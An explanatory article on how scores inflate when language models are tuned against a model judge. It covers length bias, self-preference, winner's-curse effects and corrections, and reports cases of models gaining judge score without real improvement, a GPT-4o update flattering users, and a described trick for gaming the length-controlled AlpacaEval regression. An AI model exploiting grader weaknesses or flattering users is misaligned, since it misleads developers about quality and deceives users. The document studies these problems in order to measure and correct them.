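# Score inflation when models are optimised against a model judge: length, self-preference and reused eval sets

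## How does a model judge come to decide which changes are kept?

Score inflation occurs when an evaluation score rises by more than the graded work improves. It has become a practical problem for developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because they often have one language model (the judge) grade the output of another and then keep whichever version scores best. The version being tested, called the candidate, can be a model, a prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every task) or an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser). After a few dozen rounds, the score can be much higher even though the work has barely changed. Some of the rise may come from answers that happen to suit the judge's weaknesses, and some from luck on a small set of test items.

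### Why models grade models

A short program can check a sum or run unit tests on code, but it can't check much of what people ask of a chatbot. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote 80 open-ended questions, one of which asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. They saw no realistic way to write grading rules for such questions, and older automatic metrics, which count words shared with a reference text, did not work either. People can grade the answers, but this is slow and expensive, so they tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, instead. It agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

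Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, describes the same trade-off for working engineers. Grading with code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it fails valid answers in an unexpected form. Human experts are the gold standard and the most expensive option. A model judge can grade free-form work at scale, but it costs more than code, its verdicts vary from run to run, and it needs calibration against human graders.

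### Three formats and the win rate

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a typical prompt, in which the judge is given a news article and two summaries and must say which is better by replying only "Summary 0" or "Summary 1". The order of the answers can sway the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. Their remedy was to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer won both times.

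The usual summary of many comparisons is the win rate, the share that the candidate wins against a given opponent. *PublicAgent* (2025), which describes a system for analysing public data, uses a common scoring: 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Then

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

A hypothetical candidate with 48 wins, 20 ties and 32 losses has a win rate of 58% if each tie counts as half a win. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge had no overall preference for either side. Some studies drop the ties, which makes the same record 48 out of 80, or 60%, so win rates from two studies are comparable only if both studies treat ties the same way.

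Direct scoring needs only one answer. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge gives its reasoning and then rates a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* says this format suits tasks that have no second response for comparison. Direct scoring also scales better than pairwise grading, where the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. However, Zheng and colleagues note that direct scores can miss small differences and may shift when the developer changes the judge model.

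A binary rubric breaks quality into criteria that the judge marks as met or not met. For a customer-service agent handling a refund, Anthropic's guide suggests criteria such as "Resolution was clearly explained". The score is the share of criteria met, sometimes weighted. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studies one large example, HealthBench, which has 5,000 test cases for medical chatbots and 48,562 criteria. Some criteria are negative, so an answer loses points for meeting them.

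### The loop

Each format's results can be averaged over a set of items to give one number per candidate, and a developer can use that number to decide which changes to keep. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) describes the standard arrangement. It begins with a current version, such as a one-sentence instruction. A model reads that instruction and a few tasks on which it failed, then writes several rewrites. The developer runs every rewrite on a fixed batch of items, the selection set, and scores the results. The best rewrite replaces the current instruction if it scores higher; otherwise the current instruction stays. Then the next round starts, normally on the same items.

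In the exploratory runs, a model wrote four rewrites per round for 20 rounds, so 80 candidates were scored on the same selection set, which had as few as 16 items in some runs. The tasks have known answers, so scoring them doesn't require a judge. For open-ended work, the developer uses a judge for the scoring step and keeps the rest of the loop the same.

The gate is the rule that keeps or rejects a candidate. Hu and Tang's basic gate requires a strictly higher score, so it rejects a change with no measurable effect. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on loops that improved prompts for contract review and similar work, where the final test required only that the pass rate not fall. A change with no measurable effect passes that test, provided it has passed the earlier checks.

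The same cycle runs at very different scales, including during training, where the judge's score can serve as the reward, the number that training tries to increase. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model answer school mathematics problems and then judge its own answers without seeing the solutions. Training then made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. There is no explicit gate, because each update shifts the model slightly towards whatever the judge accepted. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this use of judges back to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model ranks outputs against written principles.

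Prompt selection changes the prompt but not the model's weights. OpenAI offers developers a tool that rewrites a prompt using the results of their graders, and OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents* shows how to automate the whole cycle of grading and rewriting, using the drafting of pharmaceutical regulatory documents as its example. Best-of-N selection changes even less, since the system only generates N answers to one question and returns the one the judge scores highest.

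Some of these decisions are about whether to release a whole model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company tests many small training changes separately, combines them into one candidate and evaluates that candidate before launch. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o did well on these evaluations and in a trial with users, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI does not say how many of the evaluations relied on a model judge, so it is unclear how much a judge influenced the decision. Anthropic uses a model judge in its pre-release testing. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside guide to that testing, one model probes the candidate in 2,300 simulated sessions and a separate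 judge model scores its behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions. Anthropic wrote in its report on the model Claude Mythos Preview that the findings from testing it would inform later releases.

### Splitting a reported gain into three parts

Suppose the new version scores higher than the old one. How much of the difference is improvement?

Let J(c) be the judge's mean score for candidate c on the selection set. Let Q(c) be the candidate's true quality on the same scale, averaged over all the tasks that the selection set represents. (If J is a win rate, Q is the win rate that error-free grading of all those tasks would give.) One more quantity connects them. Imagine that the same judge graded the candidate on every task of that kind, and call the resulting average J\*(c). Then, simply by adding and subtracting,

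J(c) = Q(c) + [J\*(c) − Q(c)] + [J(c) − J\*(c)]

The first bracket is the judge's average error, B(c): how far the judge over-credits this candidate across tasks in general. The second is the sampling error, E(c): how much better or worse the candidate scores on these particular items than it would across all tasks. Writing the line once for the new version and once for the old, and subtracting, gives

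J(new) − J(old) = [Q(new) − Q(old)] + [B(new) − B(old)] + [E(new) − E(old)]

The measured gain equals the real gain, plus the change in the judge's average error (judge-side inflation), plus the change in sampling error on these items (item-side inflation). This equation is an identity, so it holds for any judge and any items, and either kind of inflation can be negative.

A judge's error distorts the comparison between two versions only if the error differs between them. If the judge gives every candidate eight points too many, the eight points cancel and the measured gain is correct. Judge-side inflation arises when the new version has more of something that the judge over-rewards, such as length, resemblance to the judge's own writing, or plausible mistakes. Item-side inflation has two sources. The best of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one (the winner's curse), and a rewrite can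 also fit quirks of the selection items that other tasks do not share. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a developer reuses test items to search for a better version, the items become part of the search as well as a measuring device.

Published studies measure each term separately. Zhou subtracts true accuracy from the judge's pass rate on a large test set not used in training, and the difference is close to B. Hu and Tang define the overstatement of a gain as the gain on the selection set minus the gain on held-out items, which are items not used to choose or revise a candidate. Their tasks have known answers, so the judge term drops out and the overstatement estimates item-side inflation alone.

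In a hypothetical example, a developer's loop replaces an old prompt with a new one, and the score rises from 63 to 75 out of 100.

| | Old prompt | New prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality (Q) | 60 | 63 | +3 real gain |
| Judge's average error (B) | +4 | +9 | +5 judge-side inflation |
| Sampling error on the selection set (E) | −1 | +3 | +4 item-side inflation |
| Reported score (J) | 63 | 75 | +12 measured gain |

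The developer sees only the bottom row. Suppose she now has the same judge grade both prompts on fresh items from the same source. The new prompt has no special advantage on these items, so on average the scores are 64 and 72, and the gain shrinks from 12 points to 8. Those 8 points still include the 5 that come from the judge, and a larger batch of fresh items would make the estimate more precise without removing them.

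To detect the 5 points, she needs a grader that does not share the judge's error. She can have people grade the fresh answers or, where the task allows, use a ground-truth check such as an exact answer match or a unit test. Either would put the prompts at about 60 and 63, assuming the human graders are reliable. This step also needs fresh items, because people who regrade the old selection set would still be grading items that favoured the new prompt.

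Hu and Tang found that scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 unused items removed the overstatement on average, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. With that much noise, a real gain of 3 points would be hard to detect.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) applies the law to judges, describing one that rewards fluent writing without checking outcomes as a proxy that can fail in this way. Noise alone can produce a version of the same problem. Hu and Tang describe a loop in which every proposed change does equal harm, so the candidates' scores differ only because of measurement error. Even with a fresh selection set each round, every change the gate accepts shows a measured gain while true quality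 falls.

A biased judge does limited damage when a developer uses it once. Suppose it gives extra credit for bulleted lists, and the developer asks it to compare two finished systems. The bias matters only to the extent that the systems differ in their use of lists. It may still put the wrong system first, but the size of the error is fixed, and the developer could estimate it from a sample of human grades and subtract it. When the same judge is used inside a loop, every rewrite that adds lists is more likely to be kept. The bias's contribution to the score can then grow each round, so a correction estimated at the start soon goes out of date. Wahi, who spent months running such loops, concludes that they optimise for the judge's error instead of averaging it out. The agreement rate of over 80% that Zheng and colleagues reported applies to single use, because it was measured on answers that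 existed before GPT-4 graded them. It doesn't show how reliably GPT-4 grades answers that a loop has selected for its approval.

Zhou ran a control to separate the effect of the judge's flaws from the effect of training against them. He trained the model twice with the same algorithm and data, using the judge's verdict as the reward in one run and an exact match to the correct answer in the other. Training on the judge's verdict inflated the judge's scores by 14 percentage points and left accuracy flat. Training on exact matches changed the gap between the judge's scores and accuracy by less than one point and raised accuracy by three, although the judge had the same blind spots in both runs. The size of the effect is specific to this set-up. The model was small and the answer format suppressed its reasoning, which left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. Zhou saw the same pattern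 without training, in best-of-N selection on code and competition mathematics.

Ren and colleagues advise against using the same judge to decide which changes are kept and to report the final score. They suggest using a stronger model or a different rubric for the final score. This helps to the extent that the two judges make different mistakes.

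## How does a judge's preference for length produce longer answers and higher scores?

Length bias is a judge's preference for longer answers beyond what their content justifies. Many judges prefer long answers, so a second judge may not correct the first. The bias is hard to measure because longer answers often do contain more, so a judge that usually picks the longer of two may be grading well. To show a bias, an experimenter has to change an answer's length while keeping its content the same, or compare the judge's choices with people's.

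### Padding and truncation

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared five judge models using 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was a rewrite of the other at about 2.8 times the length. The rewriting model had instructions to elaborate without adding new facts, so a judge with no length bias should declare a tie. The bias score is

b = share of pairs where the judge picks the longer answer − share where it picks the shorter

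It runs from −1 to +1, and a judge that always declares a tie scores 0.

| Judge | Bias score | Net choices for the longer answer, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | −6 |

The two negative scores are too small to mean much on 50 pairs. Claude chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one, which could easily be chance. The gap between Claude and Llama is much harder to explain by chance.

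A judge could also score near zero because it ignores how complete an answer is. To check this, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, ending each at a full sentence, and paired them with the originals. The longer answer was better in these pairs, and all five judges preferred it in 88% to 100% of cases. So GPT-4o and Claude could recognise a fuller answer without rewarding padding, while the other three rewarded both.

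These results date from April 2026, and newer models have since replaced all five judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the padding, and people may pad differently. The safest conclusion is that developers have to test the particular judge they use. This was already true in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues lengthened lists by repeating items. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) report in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* that, in that test, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the repetitive list over 90% of the time and GPT-4 less than 10%.

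The effect can look larger on ordinary answers, but it is harder to interpret. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons, though the winner was on average only 13 or 14 words longer. But the summaries came from different models, and the models that wrote more may also have written better.

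*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than human raters did, and Llama 3.3-70B by 9.9 points more. Two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them by about 2 points less than people did. When people called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. This figure ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish, so a correction for length bias that works in one language may not work in another.

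Where the better answer is known, there is a simpler measure, which *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses for judges that grade answers about images:

length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter

A hypothetical judge that is right 85% of the time when the better answer is longer, and 55% of the time when it is shorter, has a length bias of 30 points. Its overall accuracy on a set with equal numbers of both cases would be 70%, so that figure alone would not show the bias.

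### Length, information and human taste

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and tone. Information mass is the amount of content, which they estimated with conditional entropy, a statistical measure of how much an answer adds given the question.

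They then varied one part at a time, with GPT-4 as both the writer and the judge. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the tripled version's win rate against the original was below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. But answers written to be comprehensive beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. On this evidence, GPT-4 was responding mostly to information, and length mattered because longer answers usually contain more of it.

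This partly justifies the judge's preference, but users don't always need more information, and the information can be wrong. In one of Hu and colleagues' cases, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred a discussion of several hundred words, while people preferred a shorter reply. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* describes judges that favour the more informative answer even when the image contradicts it. In one benchmark, the more informative answer was the wrong one in 32% of the pairs, and the judges' accuracy was above 65%. When the researchers raised that share to half, accuracy fell to just above chance.

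People also favour longer answers, and in *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) they did so slightly more strongly than GPT-4 did. The study had native speakers of ten Indian languages and GPT-4 compare the same chatbot answers. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 chose the longer one about 60% of the time. The preference weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words, possibly because very long answers in these languages tended to contain gibberish.

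Saito and colleagues found a gap in the other direction. They used a set of English conversations in which people had already chosen the more helpful assistant, and people also tended to prefer longer responses. GPT-4 often agreed with people when they had chosen the longer response, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. It therefore exaggerated people's existing preference for length. The two findings are compatible because the languages and kinds of task were different, but together they show that judges don't always favour length more than people do.

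When people and the judge both prefer longer answers, whether the judge's preference counts as an error depends on what true quality, the Q in the earlier equation, means. If Q is whatever people would choose, a judge that favours length exactly as much as people do makes no error by favouring it. If Q is how well an answer serves the person who asked, people and the judge may both be wrong, and comparing their judgements won't reveal it. Most of the studies below take human preference as the standard, so their figures measure only how much more the judge favours length than people do.

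### How answers grow

When a judge prefers longer answers, the gate in a selection loop is slightly more likely to keep a rewrite that happens to lengthen them. The next rewrites start from that one, so scores and lengths rise together over successive rounds (score-length creep), even if nobody asks for longer answers.

The best early evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a developer trains a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, and then trains a chatbot to earn high scores from it. The reward model does a judge's job, reading an answer and returning a number. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, ran the process with a small Llama model on three datasets: WebGPT, which contains general questions with human preferences; Stack, which contains technical questions ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, which contains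 conversations with machine-made preferences. Average answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

Longer answers might simply have been better ones, so Singhal and colleagues separated the two effects by stratifying on length. They sorted the answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide. Answers in the same bucket have nearly the same length, so a rise in average reward within a bucket must come mostly from something else. They averaged these rises, giving more weight to buckets with more answers, and called the result the non-length reward gain. Then

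share of the gain from length = 1 − (non-length gain / total gain)

On RLCD, the average reward rose by 0.94 overall but by only 0.25 among answers of similar length, so about 73% of the gain came from the shift to longer answers. On WebGPT, the corresponding rises were 0.82 and 0.02, so length accounted for 98% of the gain. The WebGPT figure is unreliable because so few answers from before training were as long as those from after it. When Singhal and colleagues kept the trained model closer to its starting point, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 85%. They summarise length's share for the two datasets as 70% to 90%. On Stack, length accounted for only about half of the gain, perhaps because the answers were already close to the length limit.

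They also tried a reward that ignored content altogether:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

The reward is highest when an answer hits a target length, set above the model's usual length. On WebGPT, a model trained this way beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, while normal RLHF beat it in 58%. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. Language models simulating human raters judged these comparisons, and they may have had a length bias. But length cannot be the whole explanation. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer answers on WebGPT, at 141 tokens against 118, but won only 48% of the time. Training for length seems to have also made the answers more descriptive, at least while a second term in the training objective kept the model from drifting into repetitive text.

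The effect persists with better models. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two Qwen3 models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers (eight here), a reward model scores them, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. They repeated the training with GR3, a version of the reward that takes length into account, explained later in this section. They tested the models on two benchmarks that use a model judge, Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval. Only the AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for length here.

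| Model | Training | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens per answer | AlpacaEval score, length-controlled | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B | Plain GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B | GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B | Plain GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
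| Qwen3-4B | GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

Plain GRPO doubled the length of the 8B model's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto and raised the score by 13.4 points. GR3 reached a slightly higher score with almost no increase in length, so most of plain GRPO's gain evidently did not depend on the extra 1,165 tokens.

The smaller model's results are more worrying because, under plain GRPO, its score rose by 19.2 points on Arena-Hard-Auto, scored without a length correction, but fell by 6.2 points on the benchmark with one. The benchmarks use different questions, so the correction may not account for the whole difference. Still, a developer looking only at Arena-Hard-Auto would have seen a large improvement. The judge on that benchmark was not the reward model used in training, so changing judges would not have been enough to reveal the problem.

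Length does not always explain so much of the increase in scores. Hu and colleagues studied models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO made answers 39% to 45% longer and improved scores against AlpacaEval's usual reference answers. Most of the improvement remained when they used references of similar length to the candidate's answers. The gain fell from 4.7 to 3.2 points for the smallest model and from 8.3 to 7.0 for the largest.

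Growing length does not prove that a judge is at fault. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), from the data company DatologyAI, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that average output length has grown about 2.2 times a year, and about 5 times a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Li and colleagues also trained a mathematics model on exact answer checks, which do not favour longer answers. On one benchmark, plain GRPO raised the model's average output from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens and left its accuracy at 92.1%. A rise in length is therefore a reason to look for length bias, but a developer still needs a test such as stratification to find it.

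### Correcting the win rate

The most widely known correction adjusts the judge's results without changing the judge. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares a candidate's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) aims to estimate what the candidate's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

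They start by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. This is a formula that turns a sum of influences into a probability, using logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)):

probability of a win = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The model term is the candidate's general advantage over the baseline. The instruction term allows for the candidate doing relatively better or worse on instructions that are hard for the baseline. The length term is

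φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the length differences)

where φ is how strongly length sways the judge for this candidate. The function tanh rises steeply at first and then levels off below 1. Dubois and colleagues chose it because they expected each further increase in length to matter less.

After fitting the formula, they set the length term to zero, recompute the probability for every instruction and average these probabilities to get the length-controlled win rate.

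Suppose a hypothetical candidate is exactly as good as the baseline, so the model and instruction terms are zero, but its answers are one standard deviation longer. If φ is 0.8, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61, and the candidate's win rate is logistic(0.61), or 65%. Setting the length term to zero gives logistic(0), or 50%, so all 15 extra points are judge-side inflation. If the candidate's answers became two standard deviations longer, the raw win rate would rise only to 68%, and further padding could not raise it above 69%. If real judges behave like this formula, score creep from length alone should slow after the first few rounds.

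To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told models to answer either in as much detail or as concisely as possible. The raw win rate of the baseline model, a version of GPT-4, ranged from 22.9% when it was concise to 64.3% when it was verbose. After correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. Some of the advantage remained for other models. For example, asking Claude 2.1 for detail still raised its corrected win rate from 25.3% to 30.3%. The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers from anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the evidence for improvement was only suggestive (p = 0.07).

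Someone can game a regression like this by cutting nearly all of a model's answers to a few characters and leaving intact only those that beat a baseline answer of about the same length. The short answers lose and the full-length ones win, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the corrected rate was 25.9%. They then limited the size of φ, so that the regression attributes wins and losses to the model before attributing them to length. This lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

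### Penalising length during training

Correcting a reported score does nothing to stop answers from growing while the uncorrected score decides what training rewards. The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

R′ = R − λ × length

Here R is the original reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A model can then earn reward by being brief, whatever the quality of its answer. For example, if λ is 0.001, a useless ten-token reply with a reward of 0.05 ends up with 0.04, while a good 1,000-token reply with a reward of 0.80 ends up with −0.20. Li and colleagues found that additive penalties made answers shorten rapidly and worsened task reward at every strength they tried. Singhal and colleagues had earlier tried an additive penalty on three datasets. Training failed on two of them, and on the third the resulting model did worse than ordinary RLHF.

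Li and colleagues' alternative, which they call Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), divides the reward instead:

R′ = R / (1 + α × length / mean length)

The mean is the average length of the answers in the same group. With α at 0.33 and a mean of 1,000 tokens, the good reply has a reward of 0.60 and the useless one stays at 0.05. Being short no longer makes up for a bad answer, because a small reward is still small after the division. Using the group's mean also allows longer answers on prompts that need them, which a fixed limit would not.

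The difference also shows in what GRPO learns from. It compares each answer's reward with the group average, so what matters is the deviation from that average. Write S for a length score that falls as answers get longer, and use a bar for a group average. For an additive reward R + λS, the deviation is

(R − R̄) + λ(S − S̄)

When all the answers in a group are about equally good, the first bracket is close to zero and length decides which ones training favours, even if they are all bad. For a multiplicative reward R × S, the deviation is

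R(S − S̄) + S̄(R − R̄) − cov(R, S)

where cov(R, S) is the covariance of quality and length score within the group. Here R multiplies the length difference, so length has little influence among bad answers and more among good ones.

The penalty can still be too strong, so Li and colleagues choose the largest α for which a top-scoring answer of average length keeps an above-average reward in at least 99.9% of groups. This value was 0.33 for mathematics and only 0.00133 for chat, where it reduces the reward of an average-length answer by about 0.13%. A penalty that small can still halve the length of answers because GRPO divides each reward's deviation from the group mean by the spread of rewards in the group, so a tiny difference becomes a strong signal when eight answers have almost the same reward.

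If every answer in a group earns the maximum reward, only length distinguishes them in training, which then discourages the longer ones however good they are. No value of α can fix this, so Li and colleagues discard such groups.

### Removing length from the reward model

Another approach is to change the reward model itself. The simplest way is to balance its training data, but this can make the model less accurate. Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT preferences so that longer answers didn't win more often than shorter ones. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13. Accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to just 52.6%, where guessing would give 50%, because much of what the original model had learned about human preferences was a preference for length.

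In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) instead edited reward models after training. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers and computes the reward from that list. The list can be treated as a point in space. If length corresponds roughly to one direction in that space, removing that direction should remove most of length's influence on the reward.

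They found the direction using school mathematics problems. For each problem they had a concise correct answer, of about 171 words on average, and a wordier version of the same answer, averaging 477 words. They averaged the lists of numbers for the wordy answers, did the same for the concise ones and subtracted one average from the other. After scaling the result to length 1, they had a direction p that represents wordiness. For any new answer with numbers h, the edited model computes the reward from

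h − (p · h) p

where p · h is how far h extends along p. In a two-dimensional toy case with p = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), the edited answer is (0, 4): the first number, which carried wordiness, is gone and the second is unchanged.

One study measured how often each of five reward models preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one, first with the correct answer concise and then with it wordy. An older model based on DeBERTa did much better when the correct answer was wordy, which is the usual bias towards length. Several newer models did worse, because their developers had overcorrected by training them on data designed to remove that bias. These models sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a wordy right one, so optimising against one of them could make answers too short. Removing the length direction narrowed the gap between results for concise and wordy answers in both kinds of model.

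The edit only slightly reduced average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues also used the edited models for best-of-N selection, with 64 answers to each prompt. On open-ended AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate of the selected answers improved for four of the five models. On mathematics problems, the accuracy of the selected answers rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. They built a new direction for the AlpacaEval prompts from similar prompts, so a developer may have to repeat the procedure for each kind of task. The procedure also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so a developer cannot apply it to a judge available only through a company's online service.

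### When length is worth paying for

A critic of these corrections could say that they throw away real quality. If an answer is longer because it covers more, the extra credit is deserved. Hu and colleagues have the best evidence for this objection. They asked GPT-4 for concise answers, detailed answers, and answers that were both detailed and logically organised, and compared each set with GPT-4's ordinary answers. People, the raw judge and the length-controlled method gave these win rates:

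| Instruction to GPT-4 | People | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed and well organised | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw judge's rate was within about 5 points of the human rate every time, while the length-corrected rate was off by 7 to 24 points and ranked the answers people liked best below GPT-4's ordinary ones. This seems to contradict Dubois and colleagues, whose correction improved agreement with human votes. The results probably differ because they compared many different models, some of which wrote at length without adding much. Here the same model's answers were longer because they contained more substance. The regression also has little information to separate the effect of length from that of the candidate when nearly all of the candidate's answers are longer than the baseline's.

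Dubois and colleagues say their method assumes that the developer wants a comparison at equal length, which may not be true for a developer deciding between two prompts. Hu and colleagues suggest comparing each answer with a reference answer in the same length range, using five ranges of 200 words each. In their tests, the judge's results were then within about 1 point of people's on average. People's preference for detailed answers also fell, from 61.6% to 56.0%, when the reference was equally long, so some of that preference came from the difference in length or in how much the two answers covered.

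Checking answers against ground truth, where possible, can show whether extra words help. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports such a test on small models that answer questions about images. Ordinary wordiness did not improve accuracy in any of the eight groups of tasks. Step-by-step reasoning did better than concise answering in four of the eight groups for models with 2 billion parameters, but in only one for models with 4 billion. DatologyAI sells the kind of data curation that produced the concise models, so it had an interest in that result. Even so, it is sensible to distinguish padding from reasoning, which a penalty on total length does not do.

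A second objection is that judges may over-reward features other than length. Soumik also tested answers with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, with headings, bullet points and bold type. The preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Claude strongly preferred markdown even though it had shown no preference for padding. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. That gap of 17 to 40 points is large, though the human sample is tiny.

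A candidate can therefore gain score by adding bullet points without making its answers longer. Dubois and colleagues note that their regression could include other features such as lists, but someone has to suspect a feature before adding it. Some features are also much harder to isolate than length. Fein and colleagues found that reward models tend to score a correct answer lower when it begins by admitting uncertainty, and that removing a single direction reduced this bias. The same technique did not work for flattery. They could not reduce the reward models' preference for agreeing with a user's wrong answer without also reducing the preference for agreeing with a right one.

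## Do judges favour their own outputs once quality is accounted for?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over equally good outputs by others. This bias benefits only one model, whereas any model can gain from a judge's bias towards long answers or bullet points. Self-preference is a concern whenever a model grades a contest in which it also competes, for example when a company uses its newest model to compare that model with a rival's.

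How often a judge picks its own answers is weak evidence of self-preference, because the judge's model may write better answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered medical questions and then each ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also put them near the top, so most of that success was deserved. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of competing answers, but this was still slightly higher than where the other judges placed them.

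### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the error in a judge's self-win rate into two parts. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a reference model's answers to the same questions, and an answer key shows which is truly better. Four quantities describe the result:

- Acc is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is truly better.
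- SP is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer.
- LSP (legitimate self-preference) is that average over the questions where its own answer is better.
- ILSP (illegitimate self-preference) is that average over the questions where its own answer is worse.

Since every question falls into one of the two groups,

SP = Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP

The bias is the difference between how often the judge votes for itself and how often it should. Subtracting Acc from both sides gives

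Bias = SP − Acc = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

The first term, unearned credit, covers the votes the judge gives its own answers when they are worse, and the second, unrecognised merit, covers the votes it doesn't give them when they are better.

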